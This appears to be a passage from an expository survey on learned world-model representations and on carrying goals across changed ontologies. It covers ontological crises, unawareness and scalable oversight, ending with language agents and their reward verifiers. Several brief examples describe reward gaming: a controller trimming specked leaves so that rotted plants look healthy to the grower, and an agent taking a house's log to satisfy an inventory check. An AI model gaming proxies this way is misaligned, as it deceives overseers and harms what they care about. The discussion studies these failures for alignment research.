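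The environments were small, fully observed and without randomness, and the results don't cover agents trained with additional losses. Still, the results suggest a problem for a grower who wants to give a trained agent a new goal, because the goal may require behaviour that the agent rarely tried, and the agent's model is least reliable for such behaviour.

### Predicting the next representation

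A network can also learn to predict its own next representation from the current one and the action. The encoder can make this prediction perfect by giving the same vector for every image, a failure Murphy calls representational collapse. One remedy is to produce the targets with a separate copy of the encoder that the prediction error does not directly adjust. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) replaces reconstruction in Dreamer with prediction of the next representation.

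This loss favours whatever is easy to predict. Yellow specks persist while visitors come and go, so the representation may retain the specks even though they don't affect the reward. It may retain a scratch on the lens for the same reason. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested this with a moving dot on a noisy background. When the noise changed at every step, networks trained to predict representations recorded the dot's position at least as well as networks trained by reconstruction, but they failed when the noise stayed fixed.

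*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) gives a plausible explanation. Encoding a fixed background prevents collapse because the background differs between recordings, and the background is easy to predict because it stays the same within each one. A distractor that moves predictably can cause the same problem. *H-JEPA* (2026) gives a clock and a fan as examples, and adds a loss that trains the network to infer which action the agent took between two representations.

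Such a loss favours things that the agent's actions visibly change. Raffin and colleagues found that it usually preserves the position of the controlled robot but not that of a target the robot can't move. In the greenhouse, the loss would favour soil moisture over an iron shortage that watering doesn't affect.

### Matching bisimulation distances

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder so that distances between its vectors match bisimulation distances, which depend only on present and future rewards. For two recorded images i and j, with representations z and rewards r, the loss is

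( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂ )²

W₂ is the distance between the predicted distributions of the next representations. Healthy and rotted roots are bisimilar under the moisture reward, so the correct distance between two images of moist soil is 0 even if only one shows specks. Perfect training would therefore remove both the specks and the visitors from the representation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal representation of this kind keeps everything that influences the reward, now or later, so it also works for a new reward that depends only on the same things. They learned a representation for walking, kept it unchanged, and successfully used it to train a simulated robot to stand and to run. They point out that it wouldn't work for picking up objects, because the reward for walking doesn't depend on the objects. Likewise, a representation trained on moisture wouldn't work for the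 grower's real goal, which depends on root health.

| What the loss requires | What training may discard | Would the specks survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the image | details that fill few pixels | only if the network has room |
| Predict reward and value | whatever doesn't help those predictions | perhaps by accident |
| Predict the next representation | whatever is hard to predict | quite possibly, because they persist |
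| Match bisimulation distances | whatever never affects reward | not if training succeeds |

### Tests with distracting backgrounds

Researchers often compare these losses by putting moving images behind a simulated robot. When Zhang and colleagues played natural videos in the background, bisimulation distances worked better than reconstruction. In a driving simulator, their agent covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent with no separate representation loss. An agent using a related method covered only 107 metres but crashed less violently.

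Later work casts doubt on how much of this success came from the distances. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) compared five such methods across 370 task configurations. The greyscale videos common in earlier studies made the tasks little harder. Most of these methods also include a loss for predicting the next representation, and when Luo and colleagues isolated the distance loss, its benefit was marginal.

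Li compared reconstruction and self-prediction with a contrastive loss, which requires the network to pick the correct future image from a set of images. All three methods did about equally well on plain backgrounds. Self-prediction failed on all three tasks when coloured balls bounced behind the robot, and the contrastive loss was clearly best when the backgrounds were natural videos. The study was small, with three training runs per setting.

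Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) report a larger comparison in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Their agent, VIBES, must predict the reward and its own next representation. During training, a second network predicts that next representation from the full history. If the second network predicts it better than the agent does, the agent's encoder has left out information it needed, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. Because the representation has limited room, the encoder tends to drop the rest.

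The table gives average returns over six tasks with changing colours, camera angles and background videos.

| Agent | Main representation loss | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | bisimulation distances | 68 |
| DreamerV3 | reconstruction | 277 |
| VIBES, altered to reconstruct images | reconstruction | 417 |
| VIBES | reward and next representation | 701 |

On two robot-arm tasks with still photographs of rooms as backgrounds, DreamerV3 did as well as VIBES or slightly better, using about three times as many learned parameters. But the two agents organised their representations differently. When Freed and colleagues found the five nearest neighbours of images from the cube-lifting task in each representation, 41% of DreamerV3's neighbours showed the same room as the original image, compared with 8% for VIBES. For an encoder that ignored the room, the figure would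 be about 1%.

Besides distractions, VIBES can discard information that a later goal would require. In a task where a two-part arm reaches for a target, it grouped positions that differed only in how far the arm and target were rotated around the centre. The rotation doesn't affect reaching, but a designer who later wanted to keep the arm out of one corner would need the absolute angle.

Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their method must relearn the representation when the reward changes. Some recent systems avoid this by learning a general representation first. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learns from videos and actions before it learns a task's policy and reward. In the main experiments of *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), task rewards train a separate predictor and never alter the world model. These systems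 can preserve facts that the current reward ignores, but Freed and colleagues say the large ones need far more data and computation. Neither approach guarantees that the representation will retain the specks.

### What the designer still supplies

Training produces the agent state from inputs that somebody chose. The most basic is the sensor, because no loss can recover a difference that the sensor doesn't record. If the camera can't capture the leaves, every encoder will lose the specks. The available actions also matter, since several losses favour things that respond to those actions, and the reward signal shapes most of the representations above.

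Designers also set the limits of an episode, the stretch of experience between restarts. If each episode lasts a day, rot that develops over three weeks looks like a fixed background. Finally, the training data determine which situations the network encounters. A network trained only on healthy summer beds has not been trained to distinguish rot from a shortage of iron.

People also often supply a list of states to check the results. Raffin and colleagues tested an encoder on a robot that had to find a randomly placed target. They compared the encoder's representation with four numbers, the coordinates of the robot and of the target. The best correlations were about 0.5 for the robot's coordinates but only 0.24 for the target's. The agent earned a reward of 138.5 with this representation and 229.7 with the true coordinates. The researchers could make this comparison because they already knew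 which four numbers mattered.

### Giving a goal to a learned representation

The grower can't assign a reward of 1 to states with "healthy roots" when each state is a vector of numbers with no known meaning, but she can still indicate what she wants in several ways.

She might send a **reward signal**, for example by pressing the button after inspecting a root. The agent learns to predict these rewards from its representation and looks for behaviour with a high predicted total. The prediction can be wrong in situations where she has neither pressed the button nor withheld a press. Planning makes such errors more harmful because it favours plans whose rewards the agent overestimates. If a familiar plan is worth 6 and an unfamiliar one is worth 5, but the agent overestimates the second by 2, it chooses the worse plan. Further button presses can correct this, but only after the agent has tried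 the plan.

A second method uses an **example image** of the desired result. *FF-JEPA* (2026) gives the standard calculation, in which the encoder E turns the goal image into a vector and the planner chooses actions a to minimise

‖ E(goal image) − predicted final representation after a ‖²

*LeWorldModel* (2026) plans in the same way. The method needs no reward, but the picture contains details that the grower doesn't care about. Suppose she photographs a healthy bed at noon, and the representation records leaf colour and the position of the shadows. One plan ends at noon with yellowing leaves, which differ from the picture by 0.5. Another ends in the evening with green leaves and shadows that differ by 0.8. The squared distances are 0.25 and 0.64, so the planner selects the plan that ends with yellowing leaves. If the encoder has discarded leaf colour, photographs of healthy and dying plants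 may give the same goal.

*EpicWorldModel* (2026) acknowledges some of these limits, noting that a goal image may contain information that nobody has when the system is in use and that people describe many tasks more naturally in words.

A **text goal** needs another network, typically trained on captioned images, that maps sentences and images into a shared space. The grower could then ask for "a bed with healthy roots" even if she has no picture of one. But caption writers describe what they see. If most of the plants labelled "healthy" simply have green leaves, the planner may aim for green leaves when she asks for healthy roots. Text goals are less developed than image goals for this kind of model, and both *EpicWorldModel* and Li leave them to future work.

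The last route is a **probe**, a small function fitted to labelled examples to read one property from the representation. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) reports that decoders fitted after training could recover depth, free space and the layout of objects from a navigation system's prediction of the near future. The designer can test a probe on held-out labelled examples before using its output as a reward. If the probe fails the test, the property may be missing from the representation or hard to read from it.

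Success on those examples is weaker evidence. Suppose she labels 100 beds with rotted roots, all with yellow specks, and 100 healthy beds without any. A probe for specks and a probe for rot would both classify all 200 correctly. They would give different results for a bed with healthy roots but specks from a lack of iron, and for a rotted bed after the controller has trimmed off the specked leaves. An agent trained on the speck probe therefore has a reason to trim. Labelling some iron-deficient and trimmed beds would expose the difference, but she would have to think of including them.

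### Do different systems learn the same representation?

The difficulty would shrink if capable systems all came to draw the same distinctions. Huh and colleagues predicted something like this in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when their architectures, data and types of input differ. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality, and better models as closer approximations of that reality's structure.

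If this is right, a distinction such as healthy versus rotted roots might appear in any sufficiently capable system, even if no one had listed it. The grower might then need only a few labels to pick it out, and could check one system's answer against another's.

One way to measure agreement between two models is to give them the same items and compare each item's nearest neighbours. If a photograph has five nearest neighbours in each model and three of them are the same, the overlap is 0.6. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across models, and even with the human brain, "already overwhelming". It also reports that similarity correlates strongly with performance, and that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

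The evidence is stronger for some kinds of similarity than others. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for the agreement expected by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours after the correction, but the similar trend in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself can remove that trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

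Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a common measure of overall similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that shared architecture explains much of the similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that matching patterns don't show what a representation is about unless some further criterion fixes its content.

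There is less evidence for agents. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions. Freed and colleagues found that, on the same task, one agent grouped images by room and another grouped them by the positions of the gripper and cube. Those networks were small and trained for narrow tasks, so the results don't refute a hypothesis about increasingly capable models, but they do show that agents can succeed at the same task with different representations.

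Agreement about close neighbours would still be useful. If the grower labels one bed as rotted, very similar beds probably deserve the same label, and several systems might agree on which beds those are. That agreement helps less with a bed unlike any she has labelled. If all the systems learned from photographs in which rot and iron shortage look the same, their groupings could match perfectly without distinguishing the two.

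## Carrying a goal over when the states change

Suppose the grower hears about iron and adds it to the controller's list of states. The controller's model is now more accurate, but her reward function only gives 1 for moist soil with healthy roots and 0 for moist soil with rotted ones. It has no entry for moist soil that lacks iron. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and a goal defined on the old model's states has no definite value on the new ones. Until somebody supplies the missing values, the agent can't compare plans.

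His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model without atoms, the definition no longer refers to anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties agents face because they are part of the world they act on, lists ontological crises among its open problems. An agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of it, so it may well have to change models as it learns.

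A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal over observations, or over Kosoy's instrumental states, which apply to every model. Otherwise, the goal has to be translated into the new states.

### A map in each direction

De Blanc's models have finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and observations.

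He looks for a stochastic map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability distribution over the old states z. The new utility is then an average of the old one:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(z | s) U₀(z), summed over every old state z

A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, though it needn't be a true inverse.) The two maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model itself predicts, and the same should hold in the other direction. Translated states should also produce the right observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ close to A₀. The best maps minimise the total error:

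Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the starting states. For two distributions p and q, it equals Σ p ln(p/q), which is 0 when they are the same and grows as q becomes a worse approximation to p. The last two terms here follow de Blanc's explanation in words, because his printed formula has an extra map in each that makes the matrix sizes incompatible.

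The maps depend only on the transitions between states and what the agent observes in each state, not on the states' names.

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

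A hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements, found the following map in the best of ten runs. The last two columns show the result of applying the map to two possible goals.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
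| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's own example, the goal of standing at the right end, carries over exactly. The right end has its own observation in both models, so there is little doubt about which cell it is.

A goal of reaching the third cell is harder to carry over. Under the translated goal, the agent goes to the fourth cell of the new corridor. That is correct if the designer wanted it next to the cell at the right end. If she instead chose the third cell because there is a power socket two steps from the left end, the agent should stand in the new middle cell, which the translation values half as much. In the old corridor, both descriptions fit the same cell, so a designer with either reason would have written the same utility function. No method that receives only the two models and that function can give both designers what they want.

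De Blanc observes that the two maps nearly undo each other. This is true at the ends of the corridor but much less so in the middle. Translating the new middle cell into the old model and back gives the middle cell with a probability of only 0.276. Otherwise, it almost always gives one of the two neighbouring cells.

The grower's problem is worse because an iron shortage isn't between two old states in any way that matters to her. Suppose we match states only by what the camera shows. In the old model, leaves are yellow 10% of the time with healthy roots and 80% of the time with rotted ones. If an iron shortage also turns leaves yellow 80% of the time, the best match is "rotted", and moist soil that lacks iron gets a reward of 0. If it turns them yellow 45% of the time, the best match is an equal mixture of healthy and rotted, and the reward is 0.5. Matching on transitions as well would change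 these rewards, but they would still depend on how the bed behaves rather than on how much she values it.

De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is impractical for large models, and he leaves continuous states and time steps of different lengths to others. The search also found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves, so the translated goal may depend on where the search started. The method also requires the sensors to stay the same, which seriously limits its use for the grower. If she learned about iron from a soil test and connected the test to the controller, the new model would have observations that the old one lacked.

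### Can a list of states describe unawareness?

De Blanc's agent has already found its new model, but economists have studied the earlier stage, when someone is unaware of a possibility. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a person having a house built who doesn't foresee that city regulations could forbid the planned driveway. This person doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and doesn't know that they don't know, because the question has never occurred to them.

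Some economists had tried to model this with a person who fails to draw conclusions. In another of Dekel and colleagues' examples, a dog barks if a man breaks into a house, and a cat howls if a dog breaks in. Sherlock Holmes hears nothing and concludes that there was no intruder. Watson also hears nothing but doesn't see what it implies, so he still thinks there could have been a man, a dog or no intruder. He doesn't know that a man broke in, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on at every level, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But if we define unawareness in this way, the model also implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense.

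Dekel and colleagues show that the difficulty is general. In a standard state-space model, an event E is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, and U(E) is the set in which the agent is unaware of E. Ω is the set of all states, ∅ is the empty set and ¬ means "not". The argument uses four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | An agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E |
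| K(U(E)) = ∅ | An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event |
| U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E |
| K(Ω) = Ω | An agent always knows that one of the states in Ω is the true one |

Suppose there is a state in which the controller is unaware of an iron shortage, E. By the third condition, it is also unaware of U(E). By the first, it doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E). By the second, no agent ever knows U(E), so "the controller doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, which makes it the event Ω. The controller therefore doesn't know Ω, which contradicts the fourth condition. So no such state exists, and the controller is never unaware of anything.

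Replacing the fourth condition doesn't help much. Suppose we require only that an agent that knows an event also knows whatever that event implies. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that is unaware of one thing, and hence doesn't know Ω, can't know anything.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. One is that every state in the model is a real possibility. The other is that whether an agent knows a fact depends only on the set of states in which the fact is true. Together, these assumptions require the agent to understand the state space better than an unaware agent could.

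*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) denies that the theorem establishes the general claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and defends standard state spaces as models of two of them. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead generalises the state space so that several people can be unaware of things, while keeping the properties that earlier researchers asked for.

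These results are about knowledge, so they don't assign rewards to new states. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, add that models of unawareness in logic and game theory take an omniscient view, in which whoever writes the model already knows what the agent is missing. The grower was as unaware of iron as her controller, so she could not have written such a model about it.

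### Attaching the goal to consequences

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) start from the acts a person considers possible and the consequences that could follow, rather than from a list of states. They define a state as a rule that assigns one consequence to each act. If the grower can keep her plants or replace them, and the plants will either thrive or fail, there are four states.

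| State | If she keeps the plants | If she replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | thrive | thrive |
| 2 | thrive | fail |
| 3 | fail | thrive |
| 4 | fail | fail |

A bed with rotted roots usually belongs in state 3, and one that lacks iron belongs in state 4. She can list state 4 even if she has never heard of iron.

When she discovers that she can add iron to the soil, each state splits in two, depending on whether the plants would thrive if she did. This makes eight states, but every act still leads to plants that thrive or fail. If her goal assigns values to these outcomes rather than to the states, with 1 for thriving and 0 for failing, the only new value she needs is for the cost of the iron.

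Discovering a new consequence is different. Suppose the grower learns that plants can survive with permanently yellow leaves. With two acts and three consequences, there are now nine states, five of them new. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some states, and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old probabilities instead shrink in proportion to make room for the new states. If the four old states had probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new ones receive 0.2 in total, the old ones fall to 0.4, 0.08, 0.24 and 0.08. The rule preserves the ratios between the old probabilities, but the grower has to choose the 0.2 herself.

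Karni and Vierø also assume that the way a person ranks gambles over consequences doesn't depend on which acts are under consideration. Her attitude to thriving and failing plants therefore stays the same, but the value of the new consequence, a surviving yellow plant, has to come from her preferences. If she is indifferent between that plant and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of a thriving one and a 0.2 chance of a failed one, its value is 0.8. A person can usually make this comparison, but the controller has only a table of rewards, so somebody has to make it for the controller.

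A discovery can also connect a known act with a known consequence. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but had given no probability to a link between them.

Later work relaxes parts of the theory. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowed discovering a new consequence to rule out some of the old states. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled people who expect to discover something they can't yet imagine, and assigned a utility to such unknown consequences. This gives a principled way to choose a reward for the "something else" state that the grower might have added earlier. But the number would reflect her attitude to the unknown in general, not how much she would mind an iron shortage.

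### Learners that discover new states and variables

In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), Halpern, Rong and Saxena define decision processes in which the agent at first knows about only some of the states and actions. They consider unknown states a minor difficulty, because the agent can find them by trying actions it already knows. Unknown actions are harder to find, so the model includes a special "explore" action, which may reveal one. A person learning a video game explores this way by pressing buttons without reading the instructions.

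The agent's chance of success depends on a function D(j, t), the probability that the t-th attempt reveals a new action if the earlier attempts failed and j actions remain to be found. With one action left, the chance of never finding it is the product of 1 − D(1, t) over all attempts. If D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1)², this product is one half, so even an endless search fails half the time. If D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1), an endless search is certain to succeed, and the chance of failure falls to 1% after 99 attempts. Halpern and colleagues prove that learning near-optimal behaviour is impossible if discovery is too unlikely, may take exponential time if it is somewhat likelier, and takes only polynomial time if it is likely enough.

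The designer specifies the rewards for exploring, but the agent learns all the other rewards from experience. It learns a new state's reward when it reaches that state. Until then, RMAX, the algorithm that Halpern and colleagues adapt, treats an untried action as if it led to the highest possible reward, which encourages the agent to try it.

Innes and Lascarides designed a learning agent that can add variables as well as actions to its model. An expert who knows the complete model and never makes a mistake helps it. The expert interrupts only when it is doing badly, and suggests a better action for the step the agent has just taken. If the expert recommends different actions in what looks to the agent like the same state, the agent asks which variable differed between the two occasions and adds it to its model.

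Unexpected rewards prompt a similar question. Suppose the controller observes only whether the soil is moist, while the grower inspects the roots and sends rewards according to her real goal. Waiting when the soil is moist earns 1 on one day and 0 on another. No reward function of moisture alone fits both results, so the controller asks which other variable affects the reward, and the grower answers "root health". This has an advantage over methods that create unnamed hidden states, because the grower and the controller share the new variable's meaning and she can refer to it when she writes or corrects a goal.

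After such a discovery, the agent keeps its existing value estimates and assumes that the new variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise. This default is more cautious than RMAX's optimism, but the agent needs further rewards to correct either one. If the grower stopped sending rewards before the controller had seen enough rotted beds, the controller could go on valuing healthy and rotted roots equally.

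Innes and Lascarides tested the learner on two standard problems. In the larger one, a factory shapes, paints and joins parts, which gives 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent began with one of 14 variables and four of 14 actions. It converged on optimal behaviour faster than a version that discarded what it had learned after each discovery. In the smaller problem, a robot fetches coffee and may get wet in the rain. With a more tolerant expert, the agent typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because it already performed well enough to avoid correction.

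The learner's long-run error is guaranteed to stay within the expert's tolerance if every variable affects the best action somewhere. But like Keramati and Brunskill's algorithm, the learner needs a reward that already measures the right thing.

### Pointing at something in a person's own model

The methods so far assume that the goal is already definite in some model, or that a correct reward comes from outside. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a further difficulty, the pointers problem, which arises because people value hidden variables in their own models of the world. The grower wants her plants to be healthy, but she infers health from leaves, growth and smell and never observes it directly. To give the controller this goal, she has to identify what in its model corresponds to "healthy" in hers. The controller might represent fungi, iron and the flow of water through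 each root, but have no single variable that matches. A probe on a learned representation is one way to look for a match.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out conditions under which a program could recover a person's goal from their ratings even if it doesn't share their concepts. In Lang's earlier work on evaluators with a partial view, the human had beliefs about the model's states. Here the human thinks in terms of features, such as "healthy plants", each of which is present to some degree in a course of events ξ. Let λ(ξ) be the list of true feature strengths, and R the list of how much the person likes each feature. The value of ξ to that person is

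G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) R_ω, summed over every feature ω

The person rates an observation o, such as a photograph, by the feature strengths they believe are present, ε(o):

rating(o) = Σ ε_ω(o) R_ω

A program given λ and ε can look for the R that explains the ratings. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
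|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Alice's ratings of stories 2 and 4 show that non-linear telling is worth 2 to her and moral lessons are worth −1. Her ratings of the other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how she would rate any story, as long as no other feature matters to her.

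The method fails if the ratings never depend on a feature that matters. In a second example, an evaluator rates pieces of code, one of which has a security vulnerability that they don't notice. The ratings are then consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding one piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. The program can even use the piece that the evaluator misjudged, because it knows what they believed about it.

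Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs complete if the ratings leave no such ambiguity about G. A sufficient condition is that, for every possible course of events, λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the believed strengths ε(o) for the available observations.

In practice, nobody has a list of the person's features. Lang and Forré therefore suppose that the program uses its own features, with true strengths λ̂(ξ) and an estimate ε̂(o) of what the person believes, expressed in those features. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ from the program's features to the person's. It has to work for both facts and beliefs:

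Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every course of events ξ

Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o) for every observation o

If such a Ψ exists, the program's model can represent every goal and every set of ratings that the person's model can. If the program's model is also complete, any reward on its own features that reproduces all the ratings gives the correct value to every course of events. The translation Ψ only has to exist; the program doesn't have to find it or learn what the person's features are.

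The greenhouse shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose the controller's features are a constant 1, rot and iron shortage, and the grower's only feature is "healthy". If no bed ever has both problems, healthy = 1 − rot − shortage is a linear translation. For a bed with both, the formula would give −1 instead of 0, so the controller would need another feature for the combination.

The condition on beliefs matters when the grower is wrong. If the controller trims the yellow leaves from a plant with rotted roots, she sees a photograph of green leaves and believes the plant is healthy. The controller must then estimate her belief as "no rot", even though its own estimate of the plant's state includes rot. If it used its own estimate in place of her belief, it would treat her good rating as approval of rot.

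Completeness is the hardest condition here. If the grower has never heard of iron shortages, she never believes that a bed has one, so the estimate for that feature is 0 in every photograph. A translation exists, and by her own standard a bed that lacks iron isn't healthy. But her ratings are consistent with any reward for iron shortage, so the controller can't tell which is right. A richer set of features makes a translation more likely to exist, but it can also leave more ambiguity about which one is right. Prior knowledge about the goal can reduce this ambiguity. For example, if the controller knew that she disliked iron shortage exactly as much as rot, her ratings of rotted beds would determine the rewards for both.

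Lang and Forré assume that the program has the person's exact rating of every available observation, and that value is a weighted sum of features. They acknowledge that a model with a single feature called "goodness" would also fit the mathematics, but that using it would require already knowing the goal. For practical use, they propose taking the features from large general-purpose AI models, drawing on work with sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal vectors to features that people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary and leave open how to obtain accurate estimates of what people believe.

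### How people keep their goals

One reply is that people revise their ontologies and still keep most of their goals. Someone who learns that heat is the motion of particles still wants a warm house. After people understood how yellow fever spread, hospitals had to change what they did with bowls of water, but they still aimed to keep patients healthy. De Blanc himself points out that people face ontological crises, and suggests finding out how they resolve them.

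The reply is a good reason to doubt that a better model of the world must destroy an agent's goals. But in these examples, the old and new models share what people cared about. A room feels just as warm under either theory of heat, and a doctor can recognise a fever without knowing how it spreads. The warmth and the fever are like the right end of the corridor, which looked the same before and after the discovery.

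A goal about something that turns out not to exist is more like the third cell. Suppose two doctors both try to balance their patients' four humours, the bodily fluids on which older medicine based its theory of health. When they learn that the theory is false, one realises that he only wanted his patients to recover, and he carries on with better treatments. The other valued the balance for its own sake and has nothing left to aim for. Before the discovery, both doctors might have assigned the same reward to each state of the humours.

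The first doctor can carry on because he knows why he wanted the balance. The grower knows that she wanted moist soil for the sake of the plants, but her original reward table contained only a 1 beside "moist". We can easily overestimate how well people do this, since a person whose goal has shifted may not notice. Still, their example suggests that the designer's reasons should remain available after the agent starts work. De Blanc planned to translate the goal into every possible model before anyone turned the agent on. In the corridor, asking the designer whether she had counted the cells from the left or from the right would have been enough to choose between the middle cell and the fourth.

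## Agents that act through language and software

Many agents now understand language. If the corridor agent had, its designer could have told it which end she had counted from. Developers can build such an agent by connecting a large language model, which produces text, to tools such as a web browser, a terminal for typed commands or a simulator. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as text or an image. The grower could ask this kind of agent to "keep the plants in bed 3 healthy" without listing any states.

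Developers often train these agents with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt. The program that computes the score usually has access to different information than the agent does. To work out which goal the training rewards, we need to know what that program can read.

### What the agent acts on, and what the reward program reads

The simplest choice of state is the text so far, which consists of the instruction, every command and every result. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes acting on this raw history as the dominant approach in language agents. The history trivially satisfies the Markov property because it includes every earlier event that reached the agent. But it keeps growing and never repeats, and a long task can produce more text than the model can process.

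In *GROW*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a shorter state for an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The state is the current screen, or a few recent ones, together with an instruction such as "mine gold ore". They call the resulting decision process an MDP, although recent screens generally lack the Markov property. For example, the screens don't show the location of a cave that the player turned away from ten minutes ago.

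The agent receives only the images and the instruction. A verifier built into the environment monitors changes in the player's inventory and in which creatures the player has defeated. It gives a score of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The training method runs several attempts at the same task and splits them into single steps. Step t of a successful attempt with H steps gets a reward of γ^(H − t), with γ = 0.995, so the last step gets 1 and a step 200 steps earlier gets about 0.37. Every step of a failed attempt gets 0. Training then favours actions that score above the group's average.

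On a benchmark of over 800 tasks, the agent completed 68.4% of those that involved crafting and smelting, compared with 39.1% for the best earlier agent, and it also improved at gathering and fighting. But a verifier that reads only the player's inventory would accept a birch log taken from the wall of somebody's house as well as one from a tree, even though the house would be visible on the agent's screen.

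In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a POMDP to model a household robot that they train in simulation. The hidden state is part of the simulator's memory and contains the exact position of every object, the simulator's internal variables and a "World Graph", which records the objects in or on each piece of furniture. The agent receives camera images, feedback from its tools and a short memory that it writes itself.

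The reward comes mainly from changes in the World Graph. If the task is to move a cup from the table to the cabinet, the cup must disappear from the table's list and appear in the cabinet's. The agent earns 1.5 for each of these changes and a bonus of 2 when both are complete, along with smaller rewards for progress. It loses 2 if it puts the cup on the wrong piece of furniture. The attempt succeeds if the World Graph contains all the required changes at the end.

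| State the agent acts on | Example | What the reward program reads |
|---|---|---|
| Text so far | an agent in a terminal | whatever the task's tests inspect, such as certain files |
| Recent screens and an instruction | GROW in Minecraft | changes in inventory and defeated creatures |
| Images and a short memory, with a hidden simulator state | the household robot | mainly the World Graph |

The World Graph is much coarser than the hidden state. The simulator has enough information to determine whether the cup is to the left of the plate, but Mi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks can't yet express such a goal. The graph also has a single entry for the cabinet, so the reward program can't distinguish a cup on the top shelf from one on the bottom shelf.

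The trained agent can act without a World Graph. Mi and colleagues used the graph to help define success in simulation, but the agent never had access to it. They transferred the agent to a physical robot without retraining it, and it completed 78.3% of 60 household tasks, with a separate model controlling the arm movements.

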